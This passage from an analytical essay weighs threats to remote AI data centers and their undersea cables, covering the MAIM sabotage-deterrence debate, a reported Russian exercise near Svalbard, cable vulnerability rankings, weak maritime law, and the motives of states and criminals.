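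The United States has not said how it would respond to any of these attacks on an AI company. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, a national strategy for deterring attacks on AI ranked tenth among the security projects. The strategy would combine a detailed, largely secret plan for officials with a short, deliberately vague public statement to warn other governments. Possible responses include sanctions and diplomatic penalties.

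### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think AI projects should remain vulnerable to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a balance they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. Because every state knows this, all should be deterred from trying. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which discouraged the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

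States would begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention cutting cables in this ladder of sabotage, but in Delaney's version the step above cyberattacks includes hiring American criminals to cut fiber, damage power connections or blow up data centers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building large data centers in remote places. Their aim is to limit civilian deaths in a strike, which would make a wider war less likely, and not to protect the weights. Delaney lists the same advice for people who want the doctrine to work, and adds that they should not pursue SL5, because rivals need to see into each other's projects. Under this doctrine, Greenland is a good location partly because an enemy could attack a site there more safely, whereas a developer that chose Greenland to keep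 its weights secret would want nearly the opposite kind of site.

A cable cut is a poor way to stop the development that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. That work could continue inside one data center for weeks without a cable, and any foreign spies monitoring the project over the network would lose their access.

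A cable cut would also be a poor way for a rival to warn a developer that it has gone too far, because the developer would have to know that the break was deliberate and not caused by a trawler. The rival could say so privately, but would then give up the deniability that made the cut attractive.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the doctrine more generally. They contrast it with nuclear deterrence, which worked because a launch is unmistakable, the victim knows who did it and retaliation is almost sure to succeed. In AI, nobody can say exactly which step would justify an attack, and a rival may not see that step happen. The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

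Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these comparisons are misplaced because MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and so needs no retaliation afterward. They add that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody learns who was responsible. They also argue that a deterrent can work without a precise limit, noting that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would follow.

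Their answer on attribution is convincing for attacks that reliably wreck a project, because a developer who expects to lose the project has a reason to hold back whoever the attacker is. It is much less convincing for cable cuts, because a developer facing a few weeks offline will buy satellite capacity and carry on.

MIRI's objection that sabotage mostly just delays AI projects is harder to answer. Its author took part in war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and never saw the sabotage stop either side. MIRI admits that there were few games, and the players may have underestimated the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that delays are still useful because they make racing less worthwhile and show how far a rival is willing to go.

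Delaney's personal estimates are a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together they imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. An ordinary cable cut would cause far less than a six-month delay. A midwinter break in the ice could last that long, but it would delay American AI only if it stopped research as well as customers' access.

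Securing a remote data center, such as one in the Arctic, against sabotage and theft could raise the risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models.

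That danger depends on rivals believing that one country is about to gain overwhelming power. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks this is unlikely because AI will improve unevenly and in many small steps. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so neither could credibly threaten to. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack, and then to disperse, duplicate and defend their AI systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Both proposals support spending on extra cables, spare parts and a second copy of the weights elsewhere.

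Spying would continue under either approach, since each government wants to know how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that there is only "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. An owner who finds an intruder on the servers usually can't tell whether the intruder was there to watch or to steal.

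### What Russia rehearsed near Svalbard

It takes separate evidence to show that a state owns a tool that can cut a deep cable, that it practices using the tool, and that its leaders have decided to use it. The evidence for a decision is by far the weakest.

There is little doubt that an adversary could cut deep-sea cables. The Washington Times (2025) described a Chinese cutting tool that works at depths of up to 4,000 meters and fits on crewed and uncrewed submersibles. The two cables between Svalbard and mainland Norway lie no deeper than 2,700 meters.

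The best evidence that an adversary has rehearsed cable sabotage is a Russian exercise that three NATO countries disrupted near Svalbard in spring 2026. Two Western officials described it to Reuters that September, and MarineLink carried the story as *NATO Allies Disrupt Russian Subsea Cable Sabotage Exercise* (2026). According to the report, Russia's deep-sea directorate, GUGI, ran the exercise, and its vessels left without completing it after allied forces confronted them. The officials declined to explain how a new cable-disabling weapon works, but the report says it is meant to leave no trace of who used it.

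Russia damaged no cables. The officials said the exercise simulated what Russia would do in a conflict with NATO, so at most it is evidence of a plan for war. During the operation, British and Norwegian officials took their findings to Moscow, hoping that Russia would hesitate to use a weapon it could no longer keep secret.

Most of the details come from two anonymous officials whose governments benefit from publicity about Russian threats. But Britain and Norway had announced in April that they had uncovered covert Russian activity in the area, and Norway's defense minister confirmed the joint operation on the record. The Kremlin denies conducting sabotage in NATO countries, and Russia's defense ministry didn't respond to Reuters.

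Statistics on ship movements are much weaker evidence. The risk analysis firm Windward counted 13,079 vessels that sailed slowly over or near seabed infrastructure in the North Sea in 2025, up 52 percent from the year before. In the South China Sea region the number rose 88 percent, to 18,401. Very few of these ships can be spying, because ships also drift while they wait for a berth or a new order. In the Baltic, where ships have damaged many cables, Windward counted only 526, slightly fewer than in 2024. Mapping cables in international waters is legal in any case.

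### The ranking of Pacific cables

For a commission that advises the US Congress, the China Strategic Risks Institute ranked trans-Pacific cables by their exposure to covert sabotage. According to CircleID's *Google and Meta Undersea Cables Rank Among Pacific's Most Vulnerable to Sabotage*, the ranking is based on water depth, shipping traffic, ownership, closeness to Chinese maritime claims and connections to Taiwan. The Trans-Pacific Express cable ranks as the most exposed, followed by the E2A system, which Verizon partly owns. Google's TPU cable is third and Meta's ORCA fifth.

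E2A, TPU and ORCA are still under development, so their ranks in the index cannot reflect any attempt to damage them. The index uses geography and ownership to estimate how easily somebody could cut a cable and how much China might want to, and does not record any plans to do so.

The factors CircleID lists also leave out how much the places a cable connects depend on it. Traffic has many other routes after a cut in the Pacific but may have none after a cut off Greenland, so the ranking could greatly understate a remote site's risk of going offline.

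*China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance* (Macias, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tracked more than 200 research vessels from 2020 to 2025. It compared China's fleet with those of 47 other countries and found that Chinese ships spent a larger share of their time near critical infrastructure on the high seas. The paper concludes that China would "undoubtedly" try to sabotage this infrastructure in a future conflict.

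The ship tracks could mean that China's navy is preparing to cut cables, or that it is mapping the seabed for submarine warfare, and some of the voyages must be ordinary science. CircleID reports that one of the ships, the Ke Xue, also operated near Russia's Polar Express cable in the Bering Sea, which China would have little reason to attack.

### Small penalties on the high seas

International law does little to deter sailors from cutting a cable far from shore. Article 113 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country to make it an offense for its own ships and people to break a cable on purpose or through serious carelessness. The rule covers the high seas and exclusive economic zones. The article sets no minimum penalty and doesn't give other countries the right to board the ship or try the crew.

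Some national laws are very old, such as the American statute of 1888, which set a maximum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine for deliberate damage. That fine is no more than 1 percent of CSIS's figure for a cheap repair. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026) lists gaps in maritime law among the cable network's weaknesses and finds that cooperation through the G7 and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) has produced little concrete action.

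Navies have slightly more power under an 1884 treaty, which lets a warship check the papers of a vessel suspected of breaking a cable. In 1959, after several transatlantic cables had broken, an American warship used this power to board the Soviet trawler *Novorossiysk* off Newfoundland. But many countries never joined the treaty, and the power to check papers does not include the power to arrest.

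A coastal state has full powers close to shore. In February 2025 the cargo ship Hong Tai 58 stopped near a cable between Taiwan and the Penghu Islands, ignored the coast guard's radio calls and dropped its anchor shortly before the cable failed. Taiwan detained the ship and its Chinese crew, which allowed it to try the captain (Collins 2026, *Cutting the Line*). If the cable had broken 200 kilometers from shore, Taiwan would probably have had to ask Togo, whose flag the ship flew, to prosecute.

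The Finnish appeal ruling on the Eagle S could weaken this protection for crews, because the judges treated the alleged crime as having happened where the damage was felt. Other countries' courts don't have to follow the ruling. Foreign courts couldn't act against the vessels near Svalbard, because a navy's ships on the high seas are immune from the jurisdiction of other states.

### A rival state in peacetime

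A state that is not at war and wants the weights would rather break into the servers than touch the cable. If tapping the cable were cheap, it would do that too, to collect customers' conversations and get an idea of the site's activity, and it would keep both operations secret. Cutting the cable would give the owner a reason to lay another, so the state would do better to save that for a crisis.

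China is best placed to profit from a stolen model, because it has the engineers and at least some of the chips to do so. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason for sabotage, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. That matters for the Arctic sites, because Russia is the closest hostile power and the one that practices with submersibles there.

Russia might also cut an Arctic cable for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Three American officials told Reuters that some US intelligence analysts are increasingly concerned that Russia may test NATO's promise of mutual defense. Western officials said that cutting cables could be a large part of such a test. A data center that shared a cable with a town or an air base would lose its connection too, even if its owner had kept the site's purpose secret.

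### A state at war

A state at war has much less reason to hide and gains less by waiting. It would try to cut many cables at once, faster than repair ships could mend them. Hsu (2026), a former Taiwanese legislator, reports modeling of the 24 cables that connect Taiwan to the world through eight landing stations. In that modeling, cutting three groups of cables near the Bashi Channel, south of the island, would remove nearly all of Taiwan's connection. Isolating a site in Greenland would take far fewer cuts.

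The 1884 treaty would not protect the cables in wartime because it explicitly leaves warring states free to act as they wish. An attacker might still leave a cable intact if it could read the traffic, just as British codebreakers gained intelligence from Germany's rerouted messages in the First World War.

Cutting the cable would not stop a site that trains models for the enemy's military and can work without the connection. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the study behind the Help Net Security article, predicts that data centers with a military role will become targets, much as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. The attacker would then strike the power supply or the building. Remoteness would protect the site only if the site were out of range or the attacker had closer, more important targets.

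A careful state would steal the weights before a war started. Once it had a copy, it could destroy the original and lose only the chance to steal the next version.

### A criminal group

Criminals would find it hard to make money by cutting a cable. Ransomware works because the attacker can undo the damage by handing over a key, but a cable's owner will send a repair crew whether or not anyone pays. A gang could threaten to cut the cable again, but each cut on land would give the police another chance to catch its members.

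A group that breaks into the servers has better options. It can encrypt the company's files, threaten to publish customers' conversations, or offer the weights for sale. Few buyers have the chips to run a frontier model, and the most likely buyers are governments, so selling the weights is risky.

A criminal group would most want to cut the cable during a burglary. Burglars have long cut telephone wires to silence alarms, and a single server with eight AI chips costs a few hundred thousand dollars. At a remote site, this works only if the alarm depends on someone far away, because guards on the premises would still hear it. Thieves at Kangerlussuaq would also need a plane or a ship to take the servers away.

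A state could also hire criminals to cut cables, as in Delaney's example. The state would gain deniability, and the criminals would be paid without having to demand a ransom. To police, a severed cable near Narvik might look like vandalism.
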